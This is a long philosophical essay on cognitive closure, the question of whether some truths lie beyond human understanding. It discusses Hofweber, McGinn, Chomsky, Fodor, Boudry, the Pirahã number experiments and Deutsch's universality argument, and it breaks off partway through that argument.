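There were electrons before there were people, which counts against the idealist explanation of the match, that our minds somehow produce the world. In *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism*, Hofweber says that any acceptable idealism must allow that there were dinosaurs before there were humans. Without a better explanation, a perfect match would be a lucky accident, which Hofweber thinks we shouldn't expect.

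Supporters of the universality claim can offer part of an explanation, since a mind that can freely combine its concepts may never run out of new thoughts. But this doesn't explain why such thoughts should be able to represent every kind of fact.

### Fractions hidden among the integers

If there are ineffable facts, it is puzzling that we never seem to run into them. Hofweber (2016), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, imagines a creature that can represent only things whose English names begin with "b". It would constantly notice its limits, because it could think about a bus but not the driver, and about bread but not the toaster. Humans don't seem to come across things they can see clearly but can't describe at all.

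Hofweber's explanation is the *sub-algebra hypothesis*, which he introduces with an analogy in which the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …) can think and talk. They have a name for each integer, and they know about addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can ask what 4 − 7 is, and the answer, −3, is another integer. Every sum, difference and product they can ask about is also an integer, because the integers are *closed* under these operations. So it would seem to them that the integers were all there is.

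But suppose their world really contains all the rational numbers (fractions of integers). Infinitely many of these lie between 0 and 1, but applying the available operations to integers never produces them, because the integers form a *sub-algebra* of the rationals, a part of the larger system that is closed under those operations.

In his blog post for Oxford University Press, Hofweber notes that adding the single number ½ to the integers would make more numbers reachable, but not all of them. Multiplying ½ by itself gives ¼, then ⅛, and so on, and adding these to the integers gives numbers such as 2⅜. Every number produced this way is an integer divided by a power of two, which rules out ⅓. Adding division instead of ½ would make every rational number reachable.

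Hofweber suggests that the facts we can represent may be similarly closed under causes and explanations, so that if we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. We could then investigate forever without encountering an ineffable fact, even if such facts were all around us.

If this is right, ineffable facts don't matter for most of science. Biologists who ask what killed the dinosaurs can at least state the correct answer, even if they never find enough evidence for it. Ineffable facts do matter for questions about reality as a whole, such as whether everything is material. We can state both possible answers, but we may find the wrong one convincing, just as integers, if they could think, would be convinced that everything is an integer. Hofweber concludes that we should be modest about metaphysics and the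 parts of science that concern the world as a whole, but needn't give them up.

Hofweber answers the objection that the same reasoning should make us modest about counting the people in a room, since some could be invisible. He replies that we have reasons to believe in ineffable facts but none to believe in invisible people. The case for the sub-algebra hypothesis depends almost entirely on those reasons. The hypothesis predicts that we will never run into an ineffable fact in ordinary inquiry, but so does the view that there are none, so our experience gives us no reason to prefer the hypothesis unless we already have good grounds for thinking that some facts are ineffable.

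The sub-algebra hypothesis also conflicts with one reading of McGinn. If we can represent the explanation of every fact we can represent, we can represent the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. McGinn might still be right that we could never understand this explanation, but he couldn't say that no human could state it. So the hypothesis offers little support to people who suspect that a particular scientific or philosophical problem has an answer we can't express.

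The analogy also leaves out an important human ability, because Hofweber doesn't let his integers use variables or words like "some". If they could, they might ask whether some number multiplied by 2 gives 1. They would probably answer no, but the question might make them wonder. Humans can ask such questions, and mathematicians have often responded by introducing new numbers, including fractions, negative numbers and the square root of −1. Hofweber could reply that all the numbers people could ever introduce still belong to our sub-algebra, which is larger than it looks. That may be so, but humans are much better than his integers at finding what lies outside their present concepts.

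### Facts without a collection of facts

So far, the discussion has assumed that there is a collection of facts, of which humans can represent all or only some. Hofweber thinks this assumption is mistaken because of how language works. Take the sentence "Sue said that it is raining." On the view he calls *externalism*, the words "that it is raining" refer to a thing called a proposition, and the sentence relates Sue to it. On *internalism*, the words just specify what Sue said, without referring to anything.

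There is some evidence for each view. A man who fears that his mother will reject him isn't afraid of a proposition, which is hard to explain if "that his mother will reject him" refers to one. But if Sue said that it is raining, then she said something, so it seems there must be a thing she said. Hofweber replies that a girl who wants a unicorn also wants something, even though there are no unicorns.

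He concludes that words like "something" and "everything" have two uses. We can use them to talk about the things in the world, or to generalise over sentences in our own language. "Everything exists" is true on the first use, because all the things in the world exist, but false on the second, because it implies that Santa exists.

According to internalism, when we talk about every fact, we are generalising over our own sentences. "Humans can represent every fact" is then like a very long list: humans can represent that grass is green, that snow is white, and so on for every sentence in our language. Each item is true because we can represent whatever our own sentences state, so no fact is ineffable. Hofweber's full version also allows the sentences to be about any object, including real numbers we can't name.

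This may seem like a trick, and Hofweber compares it with that of someone who claims to own everything but means only everything that is his. The difference, he says, is that the owner leaves out other people's things, whereas if internalism is true there are no further facts to leave out. Asking about the aliens' sentences instead doesn't help, because if an alien sentence has a content, we can express that content too, and if it has none, it represents no fact. The aliens may have much better technology, but they can't represent more facts than we can. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of meaning, while Hofweber reaches it from an account of how we talk about facts.

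Hofweber calls his view *conceptual idealism*, and he later defended it in a 2023 book. He thinks the range of things that could be facts depends on us, because it can't go beyond what we can represent. He doesn't think that our minds make facts true or bring objects into existence, so there would have been dinosaurs even if there had never been any people. He admits that internalism is a largely empirical claim about language, and that other philosophers reasonably disagree with it. If externalism is right, he thinks we should believe in ineffable facts and accept the sub-algebra hypothesis.

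Nagel's nine-year-olds seem to pose a problem for Hofweber's view. Suppose they had a simple language of their own and could never acquire the concept of a derivative. By Hofweber's reasoning, they could truly say "We can represent every fact", because they would be generalising over their own sentences. They could also conclude that nobody can represent more facts than they can. But we can, since we can represent facts about derivatives. Hofweber needs to explain why we aren't making the same mistake about the aliens. He would say that the aliens' sentences can't have any content that ours lack, but the nine-year-olds could say the same about our sentences. This suggests that a claim about how we use "every fact" can't settle whether other minds could think thoughts that ours can't, though internalism may still be right about English.

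### Filcheva and the form of thought

Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also rejects ineffable facts, but for reasons drawn from Immanuel Kant. She thinks Hofweber's structural ineffability, in which representing a fact requires a form of thought that humans lack, makes no sense. She starts from Kant's idea that thought and language can represent something only if they have a logical form, such as that of a sentence saying an object has a property.

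One possible counterexample is a language made up entirely of sentences like "It is raining", in which "it" doesn't refer to any object. Some philosophers have suggested that such a language could describe a world without objects. If they were right, a language could describe reality without sharing the basic structure of ours. Filcheva argues that this wouldn't be a genuine language.

Filcheva also disagrees with Nagel about realism, the view that the world is independent of our minds. Nagel thought a realist had to allow for facts that we could never conceive. She argues that realists should reject ineffable facts.

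She does think that one aspect of reality may be ineffable, namely the explanation of why anything exists at all. In her view, anyone could grasp this explanation only through a kind of insight that doesn't involve concepts, not by thinking that something is the case. If so, it isn't an example of a truth that no human could think, because an insight that doesn't represent anything as being the case can't be true or false.

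Filcheva's conclusion doesn't depend on how English speakers use words like "that" and "everything", so evidence about English couldn't refute it as easily as it could refute Hofweber's. It depends instead on the claim that any representation of the world must have a logical form that humans can grasp. This resembles Davidson's claim that nothing could be a language unless we could translate it, and a similar reply is that if human minds are limited, they may also be limited in what they can recognise as a thought.

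## Arguments from the built-in structure of the human mind

Even if truths beyond human thought are possible, we need a reason to believe any exist. Chomsky, Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker find one in the way human minds are built. Chomsky and Fodor argue that our minds have limits, without trying to prove where they fall. McGinn does try, arguing in detail that we can't grasp the explanation of consciousness.

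### Chomsky's problems and mysteries

Chomsky, a linguist, modelled his view of science on his theory of how children learn to talk. Children master the grammar of their language after hearing a limited sample of it, and many grammars would fit that sample. Chomsky infers that children have an inborn *universal grammar*, a set of principles that rules out most of these grammars. The principles make human languages easier to learn, but they might stop a child from learning the language of a creature with different principles.

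*Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) explains how Chomsky extends this idea. Chomsky thinks people have a *science-forming faculty*, meaning whatever parts of the mind they use in scientific inquiry. This faculty gives them access to some possible theories but not others. He calls a question a *problem* if humans could in principle answer it and a *mystery* if they could not. Before Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA, nobody knew how heredity worked, but the question was already a problem in Chomsky's sense.

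He argues that the science-forming faculty is part of our biology, that every biological system has limits as well as strengths, and that some true theories must therefore lie outside the faculty's range. According to Boudry and colleagues, he considers the existence of human cognitive limits a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

Even if it is a truism that the faculty has limits, it doesn't follow that it misses any part of reality. Vlerick argues that Chomsky confuses limits on *how* we can represent the world with limits on *what* we can represent. He imagines two creatures that can each think about points in space. One uses coordinates, while the other divides the space into frames, divides the relevant frame into smaller frames, and so on. The second creature may be unable to think in the first one's way, but it can locate the same points just as precisely.

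The example is slightly less favourable to Vlerick than it looks. Suppose the second creature always divides a frame into ten columns. A point exactly a third of the way across falls in the fourth column, then in the fourth column again when that column is divided into ten, and so on forever. The creature can specify the point's position as closely as it likes but never exactly, whereas a creature whose coordinates include fractions can write it as 1/3. So a restriction on how a mind represents things sometimes restricts what it can represent exactly. Vlerick accepts that our biology may put some truths beyond our reach, and denies only that it must.

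The comparison with language doesn't support Chomsky's conclusion either. Universal grammar would restrict the form of human languages, but not obviously what people can say in them. Even if no child could absorb an alien grammar, an adult linguist might work it out slowly with pencil and paper. Physicists learn quantum mechanics more or less this way, not the way toddlers learn to speak.

### Fodor's bounded minds

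Fodor's argument applies to every mind, whether or not it evolved. In Vlerick's reconstruction, it has three premises:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind's built-in structure restricts which thoughts it can have.
3. A mind restricted in this way cannot have some true and significant thoughts.

Fodor concludes that human minds are *epistemically bounded*. As part of his argument, he points out that really unstructured things, such as bricks, don't have beliefs and don't learn. Boudry and colleagues report that he dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent".

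The idea of an unbounded mind would be incoherent if "unbounded" meant having a structure that restricts nothing. But someone who thinks humans can understand every truth need only claim that the mind's restrictions don't exclude any truths. Morse code has very few signals and strict rules for combining them, yet a telegraph operator can use it to send any English sentence. The weak premise is therefore the third, which Vlerick rejects.

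Fodor's view that nearly all simple concepts are innate could support the claim that some truths are unintelligible to less capable minds. If people can only recombine a fixed stock of concepts, the stock may lack one that a true theory requires, and Fodor wrote that we have "no guarantee" that it doesn't. That leaves open whether any true theory is beyond us. If Carey is right that children gain new concepts when they learn to count, the stock isn't fixed.

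### What evolution would lead us to expect

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes an 1881 letter in which Darwin asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind. He worried that human convictions might also be untrustworthy, because the human mind had developed from the minds of lower animals.

Pinker gives a more definite reason for doubt. Boudry and colleagues summarize him as saying that natural selection tends to produce quick, rough solutions to problems in an animal's immediate surroundings, and to eliminate abilities that use up resources without bringing any benefit. Our ancestors could survive and have children without understanding the universe at large, so we have no reason to expect that our brains can "comprehend all mysteries". McGinn takes a similar view in his essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized*. He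 thinks omniscience is logically possible but would take too many resources for any animal, and he can find no animal that is unable to grasp something it vitally needs to know.

But our ancestors had no use for prime numbers or quantum mechanics either, and people understand a good deal about both. McGinn replies that such knowledge is an inevitable by-product of faculties that do help us survive. That is probably true, but it greatly weakens the argument. If useful faculties can have by-products as remote from survival as quantum mechanics, the fact that our ancestors didn't need a truth doesn't show that we can't understand it. McGinn accepts that we have to consider each subject separately.

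Some writers draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they would probably not have evolved unless they helped our ancestors make sense of the world. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, concludes that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve "must be an intelligible world".

Rescher is right that intelligence would be useless in a world without patterns that a brain could detect. But rats evolved in the same world as we did, and their brains are also worth the energy they use. If his reasoning proved that evolved minds can understand everything about their world, it would prove that rats can understand electrons. It supports only the weaker claim that people should be good at understanding whatever affected their ancestors' survival, such as where fruit grows or what a rival is about to do. The explanation of consciousness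 may not be one of those things, because you can see that someone is angry, and get out of the way, without knowing how a brain produces anger.

Pinker and Rescher can therefore both be right about evolution. How much else we can understand depends on how far our practical abilities happen to extend, and we have to look at particular subjects to find that out.

### McGinn's case about consciousness

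McGinn's 1989 argument about consciousness has four steps:

1. The brain has some natural property, P, that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. We can't discover P by introspection.
3. We can't perceive P in the brain.
4. We can't arrive at P by inference from what we perceive in the brain.

McGinn thinks that some property of the brain, P, explains consciousness. He thinks we could look for P only by examining consciousness directly or by studying the brain, and that neither method can reveal it, so he concludes that we will never grasp it.

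McGinn supports the first step by comparing consciousness with life. Life developed from lifeless matter, and we expect this to have a natural explanation whether or not anyone can find it. He thinks it is as implausible for the link between brains and consciousness to be a miracle, or a brute fact with no explanation, as it is for the origin of life. Some philosophers accept that the link is a brute fact, so in their view there is no P for us to miss.

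The claim about introspection is hard to dispute. You can attend to a toothache for as long as you like and learn nothing about how it depends on your brain. Analysing the concept of pain does not help either, just as biologists could not discover how life began by reflecting on the concept of life.

McGinn also argues that we can't understand how a property of a bat's brain explains what the bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. His reason is that we couldn't understand this explanation without understanding what it explains, so we would have to grasp what the bat's experience is like. He thinks we can't, because we don't have such experiences ourselves.

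Even if this is right, it rules out only a completely general theory. McGinn himself takes it to show that even if we solved the problem for human beings, we still couldn't solve it for bats and Martians. It may not show even that much. Knut Nordby, the colour scientist who saw no colours, could presumably explain why a mixture of red and green light looks yellow to other people. He could partly explain an experience he couldn't imagine, and a theory we worked out from human experience might similarly cover bats. McGinn would reply that Nordby's explanation lacked the most important part, which is how the brain's activity gives rise to that particular experience.

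A surgeon who looks at a conscious patient's brain can see its colour and shape but not what the patient is feeling. McGinn argues that P can't be perceived either. He invites readers to think of a perceptible property of the brain that would remove their puzzlement about consciousness, and predicts that they will fail, just as they would fail to think of a visible feature of a rock that explained how it could be conscious. He thinks this is because our senses present things as arranged in space. Spatial arrangement can explain why water is liquid, because both liquidity and the behaviour of molecules are spatial, but consciousness doesn't seem to be made of smaller things in space.

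People often can't imagine a discovery until someone makes it, so their failure to imagine this one is weak evidence that nobody could. But because McGinn accepts that scientists can discover things nobody can perceive, his conclusion depends mostly on the claim about inference.

Here he relies on what he calls a principle of homogeneity, according to which the theoretical concepts we form resemble what we have observed. For example, people arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. Doing the same with the brain would only give us smaller pieces of brain. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, objects that scientists have many concepts, such as energy, spin and valence, that they didn't form by analogy with things in space. Spin can still serve as an example even though physicists at first pictured the electron as a tiny rotating ball,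 because they later gave up the picture and kept the concept.

McGinn also has an argument that doesn't depend on spatial analogies. To explain physical observations of the brain, scientists need only properties that bear on those observations. They can explain why a neuron fired without mentioning consciousness, so they don't have to mention the property that explains consciousness either. Pérez's examples don't answer this, because scientists introduced energy, spin and valence to explain physical observations.

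However, the argument covers only what scientists could infer from studying the brain alone. In many experiments, researchers also record what a volunteer reports seeing while they measure the volunteer's brain activity. They must then explain why this activity goes with that experience, and a property that connects the two would be directly relevant. McGinn deals with introspection and perception separately and doesn't show that combining them is hopeless. In answering a different objection, he even insists that we can recognise intelligible connections between things we know through different faculties. He could reply that such experiments yield only correlations, and that we have nowhere to get the concept that would explain them. That may be true, but his argument about physical observations doesn't establish it.

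McGinn doesn't think greater intelligence would help us, as it might help the chess child. He says our descendants will be just as baffled, however large their frontal lobes, as long as they form their concepts of the brain and consciousness through perception and introspection. The explanation might even be fairly simple, since consciousness seems to have evolved long before language. He suggests that a mind might escape the limit if it could think about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without relying on either faculty. This concession is surprising because humans already have mathematical concepts and use them to describe much of nature. McGinn needs to explain why we couldn't also use them to describe P.

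### Understanding by combining parts

In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn offered a more general account of why we can't understand some subjects. He conjectured that people understand things by identifying basic elements and the laws for combining them, which he called "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Geometers build figures from lines and planes, linguists describe how words combine into sentences, and physicists explain large objects by their particles. McGinn thinks we can't understand conscious experience this way, because it isn't the result of combining brain components according to laws. If we have no other way of understanding things, we can't understand how the brain produces consciousness.

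Pinker finds it plausible that some truths are unintelligible to the human mind. He says the mind gets its power from combining things, whereas consciousness and free will seem to be everywhere at once and nowhere at all.

Vlerick doubts that all science fits the CALM pattern, and mentions economics, epidemiology and climate science as exceptions. Climate science is an odd choice, because climate models divide the atmosphere into grid cells and use physical laws to calculate how each one affects its neighbours. Epidemiology is a better example, because researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer largely by comparing smokers with non-smokers, before anyone could trace the process through the parts of a human cell. But McGinn could say that they didn't really understand why smoking causes cancer until biologists found the mechanism, which does fit the pattern.

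Pérez's more damaging criticism is that even if one part of the mind works in the CALM way, McGinn hasn't shown that we have no other way of understanding things. The success of CALM theories in physics and linguistics shows that this way of thinking works well for some subjects, but not what would happen if someone tried another way on a different subject. McGinn himself calls the conjecture highly speculative.

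He also has to show that consciousness doesn't fit the pattern. People once found it just as hard to see how a living thing could consist entirely of lifeless parts, but biologists now explain a great deal about life in terms of such parts. McGinn would say the cases differ because growth and reproduction are themselves processes in space, while experience doesn't seem to be. If so, the CALM conjecture needs the same claim about space that he used in 1989, and gives that claim little independent support.

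### From bafflement to closure

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of equivocating on the word "understanding", which can mean either having an accurate theory or finding a theory intuitive. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes around the Earth, is easy enough to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics may be the reverse. Physicists can use the Schrödinger equation to predict how particles behave, even if nobody can intuitively grasp how a particle could be in two places at once.

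McGinn wants to show that humans can't have the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry say that he shows, at most, that we couldn't make intuitive sense of it (imaginative closure), and that it doesn't follow that we couldn't have it (representational closure). They point to passages in his 1993 book in which he writes that nothing plausible suggests itself and that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". They claim only that McGinn's argument fails, not that humans are open to every truth.

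The objection works well against his claim about perception, which depends on what readers can imagine without feeling baffled. It works less well against his claim about inference, where he argues that no method of forming concepts would lead us to P, and that people who lack a concept of P can't write down a theory that requires it. Vlerick and Boudry mostly discuss the later book, so they don't answer this part of the 1989 paper.

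A defender might also argue that bafflement is a reliable sign that we lack the theory. McGinn asks us to suppose that God offered us P "on a plate", which he considers impossible. He thinks we would then stop being puzzled. If so, our puzzlement shows that we don't have P now, but not that we never will. The example may even count against closure. If God could explain P to us and we understood it, P would pass Hofweber's incommunicability test, and our difficulty would only be in finding it. McGinn avoids this consequence by calling the gift impossible, but its impossibility is the point in dispute.

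The best way to repair McGinn's argument is probably to deny that consciousness is like quantum mechanics. Suppose scientists had equations that predicted every human experience from the state of the brain. Vlerick and Boudry would presumably count these as a true theory, even if the equations made intuitive sense to no one. McGinn could reply that the equations only describe which experiences go with which brain states, and that he was asking why any experience goes with a brain state at all. This is a fair reply, since people who ask how the brain produces consciousness usually want more than predictions.

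But the repair makes McGinn's conclusion much less pessimistic. Scientists might be able to predict what a patient under anaesthetic feels, or design a drug that removes only one kind of pain, and draw new conclusions from the equations. The theory would be intelligible to them in the sense that they could reason with it. If the equations have a deeper explanation, they would still be missing something, but McGinn would need a further argument to show that nobody could ever state that explanation.

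### Locke's prediction

The philosopher John Locke made a similar prediction in the late seventeenth century. According to McGinn, Locke thought that our ideas of matter depend so heavily on what we perceive that we can never have a true science of matter. We could never learn what solidity ultimately is, for example. Locke compared trying to explain it with trying to clear up a blind man's vision by talking to him. He also held that only divine revelation could let us understand how material objects produce perceptions in our minds.

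McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong about matter. Physicists can explain why one solid object doesn't pass through another by describing the electrons in both. Electrons repel one another, and a law of quantum mechanics prevents any two of them from being in the same state. Nobody has ever perceived an electron's state, and it is nothing like a small version of anything we can see.

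This should make us suspicious of McGinn's argument, because he also starts from what we can perceive and infers which concepts we can form. He allows for theories about things we can't perceive, but he underestimates how far scientists' concepts can depart from their observations. Pérez asks why people could replace their everyday concepts of matter with better ones but not their everyday concepts of the mind. McGinn can't answer that consciousness is a special kind of thing, since he insists that it is as natural as anything else. He suggests instead that the spatial habits of thought that make us good at physics may make us bad at understanding consciousness. This is possible, but physicists have already had to give up some of those habits to understand matter.

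A defender of Locke could argue that he was right that something about matter would remain hidden, since physicists can say what electrons do and which laws they obey, but perhaps not what they ultimately are. On this reading, he still badly underestimated how much people could find out about matter. His prediction about the mind hasn't failed yet, since there is no accepted explanation of how the brain produces experiences.

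If somebody solves a problem that was predicted to be beyond human understanding, we learn that the prediction was wrong, but continued failure to solve it never proves the prediction right. The record will therefore contain only failed predictions and open cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often such predictions are right. Locke's mistake about matter still shows that a plausible argument from the limits of perception can be wrong about what people will later understand.

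## Whether tools, notation and other people remove the limits

Locke went wrong about matter partly because he considered only what a person can learn through the senses. The physicists who later explained solidity also had instruments, mathematics and the work of earlier physicists. Boudry and colleagues think philosophers such as McGinn and Fodor make a similar mistake, because arguments from the structure of the mind concern only a bare brain, one person thinking without help. People usually think with *scaffolds*, things outside their own brains that extend what they can think, such as notation, instruments or other people.

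Perception gives the simplest example. Humans can't see ultraviolet light or hear radio waves, but they have built devices that turn both into something they can see or hear. So whether humans are closed to ultraviolet light depends on whether the devices count. Boudry and colleagues say the same about thought. No scientist could work out unaided how a planet's climate will change, but scientists can with equations and computers.

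### Tools that combine without end

These examples show only that people have got past some limits. Boudry and colleagues also argue that people can go on combining tools indefinitely. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only one kind of task. Humans may be more like a universal computer, which can run any program and fails only at tasks that demand infinite resources.

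They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that such creatures will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now have a good theory of curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong because they considered only human brains and not what people could build.

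However, people can combine a set of tools in endless ways and still be unable to do some things with them. Ruler-and-compass steps can be combined in infinitely many ways, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no combination will divide an angle of 60 degrees into three equal parts. Archimedes had already found that the task is possible if you make two marks on the ruler. Wantzel could prove his result because the permitted tools were fixed. Nobody can list all the tools that people might invent, so a similar proof about human understanding would be much harder to find.

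Boudry and colleagues use this difficulty to argue against McGinn. They say that anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us closer to solving it. This is a reasonable demand to make of someone who names a particular mystery, but less so of someone who thinks that some truths are probably beyond us without claiming to know which. Boudry and colleagues can't prove that tools will let us reach every truth either, and they accept that inquiry might come to an end.

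If there is a limit, they expect each advance to take more effort than the last, with no definite point at which progress becomes impossible. The physicist Max Planck expected something like this, writing that every advance makes the next task harder and the division of labour more necessary. The growing teams of inventors in Jones's patent records are consistent with this view, but teams could also grow if every truth was within reach and people simply had more to learn. And an absolute limit in one subject, such as consciousness, could easily go unnoticed if science as a whole was only slowing down.

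### How physicists came to work with quantum mechanics

Boudry and colleagues test their view against quantum mechanics, which may be the scientific theory most notorious for being impossible to understand. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought he could safely say that nobody understands it. Physicists still use it successfully every day, with help from mathematics, experiments and analogies.

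Mathematics lets physicists describe things that nobody can picture. In older physics, you can describe a ball by its position and speed. In quantum mechanics, physicists usually give each possible result an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size is the probability of that result. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out.

Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes, and the amplitude for each is ½. If you block either route, the particle arrives with probability (½)², or ¼. If you leave both open, you add the amplitudes before squaring, which gives (½ + ½)² = 1, so the particle always arrives. But a small change in the length of one route can turn its amplitude into −½. The sum is then zero, and the particle never arrives. Opening a second route can therefore stop light from reaching a place it would otherwise sometimes reach.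 (Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, but this example doesn't need them.)

Anyone who can square a fraction can follow this calculation, but without experiments nobody would have had a reason to believe it. When physicists send electrons one at a time towards a pair of slits, each leaves a single dot on the screen behind. After thousands of electrons, the dots form stripes separated by gaps where hardly any land. The theory predicts the stripes very accurately, even though a single electron seems to have nothing to interfere with.

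Analogies help physicists think about the mathematics. J. J. Thomson compared the atom to a plum pudding, and Ernest Rutherford compared it to the solar system. Physicists have given up both models, but students still learn Rutherford's on the way to a better theory. Boudry and colleagues point out that one analogy can rest on another. People once found it hard to believe that planets go round the Sun, and Newton made orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain.

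Waves are a more lasting analogy, and they explain much of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A short pulse on a pond has a fairly definite position, but it must be a mixture of many wavelengths. For any wave, the spread in position, Δx, and the spread in wave number, Δk, satisfy ΔxΔk ≥ ½. (A larger wave number means a shorter wavelength.) In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum p equals ħk, where ħ is a very small constant. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by ħ gives Heisenberg's principle, ΔxΔp ≥ ħ/2. The trade-off is familiar from ponds, but it is strange that a particle's momentum is related to a wavelength at all.

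According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, whereas experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they work out the right one. Experts can also tackle problems that aren't in any textbook. They can reason with the theory, so it is intelligible to them.

The thing that the amplitudes describe is still hard to picture. Physicists can instead use *Wigner functions*, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. The two methods give the same predictions, but a probability below zero is no easier to imagine than an amplitude. Boudry and colleagues say that physicists don't even try to agree on one true picture of a quantum state.

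The case shows that people can be thoroughly baffled by a subject and still develop a theory they can use. It is weaker evidence that scaffolds will always work, because Boudry and colleagues picked a subject where scaffolds had already worked. They also allow that there might be a future theory that nobody can grasp.

### Counting without number words

Psychologists have tested one tool, number words, by studying people who don't have them. The Pirahã are a people of about 700 in the Brazilian Amazon. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, checked whether their language has any exact number words. When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, all six speakers used *hói* for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and removed them one at a time, other speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore seems to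 mean something like "few".

In the study's other experiment, fourteen adults tried to match a number of spools with the same number of balloons. Caleb Everett, who was not one of the 2008 authors, and the linguist Keren Madora later repeated three of the tasks with fourteen other Pirahã adults.

| What the experimenter did with the spools | Correct in 2008 | Correct in the replication |
|---|---|---|
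| Put them in an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 (96%) | 32 of 56 (57%) |
| Put them in a line of uneven groups | 50 of 56 (89%) | Not repeated |
| Put them in a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Put them in a line, then hid them | 24 of 56 (43%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped them one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 (33%) | Not repeated |

The participants in the 2008 study did well when they could put each balloon next to a spool, but badly when they had to keep track of the quantity across time or space. Their errors grew with the number of spools, as one would expect if they were estimating. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for remembering and comparing exact quantities. They don't think the words create the idea of an exact quantity, because people without the words knew that one balloon too many was wrong. But they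 acknowledge that someone can do the easiest task by putting down one balloon per spool, without thinking of the whole set as, say, seven.

Psychologists disagree about how well Pirahã speakers do on the easiest task. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that they made mistakes even on this task. Frank and colleagues suspected that his batteries had rolled around on an uneven surface, but that can't explain the replication, which used spools and balloons on a table. Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, attributes the different results to Madora having taught invented number words in the village where the 2008 team worked, without the team knowing. He admits that he can't be certain this made the difference. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* mentions that Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief at the 2008 results and that Elizabeth Spelke raised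 the possibility of experimental bias.

Comparisons between peoples are hard to interpret because the peoples differ in much more than their number words. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by testing 30 adults from a single people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom can count much further than others. Participants matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, describe these results as showing that people who could count only to about twenty still did fairly well on simple matching, and that their limits appeared as the tasks became more complex. People who can count further may also have had more practice with such tasks, so number words may not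 fully explain the difference.

Other evidence suggests that performance depends on having some suitable tool. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that English speakers who are kept from counting match quantities much as the Pirahã do. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne and relied on spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used. Young notes in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that patterns of counters on an abacus can also represent very large numbers without words.

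If number words only help people remember, they remove a limit of memory, which Hofweber would call *de facto*. If people need them to think of exactly seven things, as Carey's account of children suggests, a tool can also supply a missing concept. The second possibility would matter more for the question of closure, but the experiments don't yet show which is correct. On either view, a limit that looked like part of a person's mind depends on the tools the person has learned to use.

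### Who understands when nobody knows the whole

Boudry and colleagues think other people are perhaps the most important scaffold. They say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but that the scientific community does. The philosopher Ronald Giere called this distributed cognition, and Dennett called it "distributed comprehension". Dennett thought that people resist the idea because they admire the lone genius who understands everything.

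In the chess example, a thousand children could each take one of the thousand branches in the explanation of the forced mate, check that every move is legal, and confirm that the branch ends in checkmate. If someone also checked that the branches covered every possible defence, the group would have established that the mate was forced. But no child would see why the defence was hopeless, and it isn't clear that anyone else in the group would either.

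The Higgs discovery differs from this because many physicists understand what the particle is and how the main pieces of evidence fit together, even though they rely on colleagues for the details of the detectors. Each of them could learn more about any one part, and they can question one another when two parts seem to conflict. This is much closer to ordinary understanding than a thousand separate checks are. Boudry and colleagues' example therefore shows that a group can know far more details than any member does, but not that it can understand something when no member understands even the outline.

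Whether a group of people counts as a mind is partly a matter of definition. If it does, the truths it can reason with are intelligible to the group, but a person who wants to understand them individually may still be unable to. Dividing the work helps only if each person can understand a part, so a thousand people who all lack a necessary concept may be no better off than one.

### Deutsch's universality claim

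A single child could check the thousand branches one after another, given enough time and paper. The physicist David Deutsch thinks such help is enough to remove every limit on what people can understand. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can make up for both. In a 2011 radio interview transcribed by Jordan (2012), he said that only the laws of physics limit our abilities, not our own constitution.

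His argument for the universality claim goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of a universal computer by hand.
3. Thinking is a form of computation, so when another mind understands an explanation, it is running some program.
4. A person could run the same program.
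5. Therefore, no explanation that another mind can understand is closed to people.

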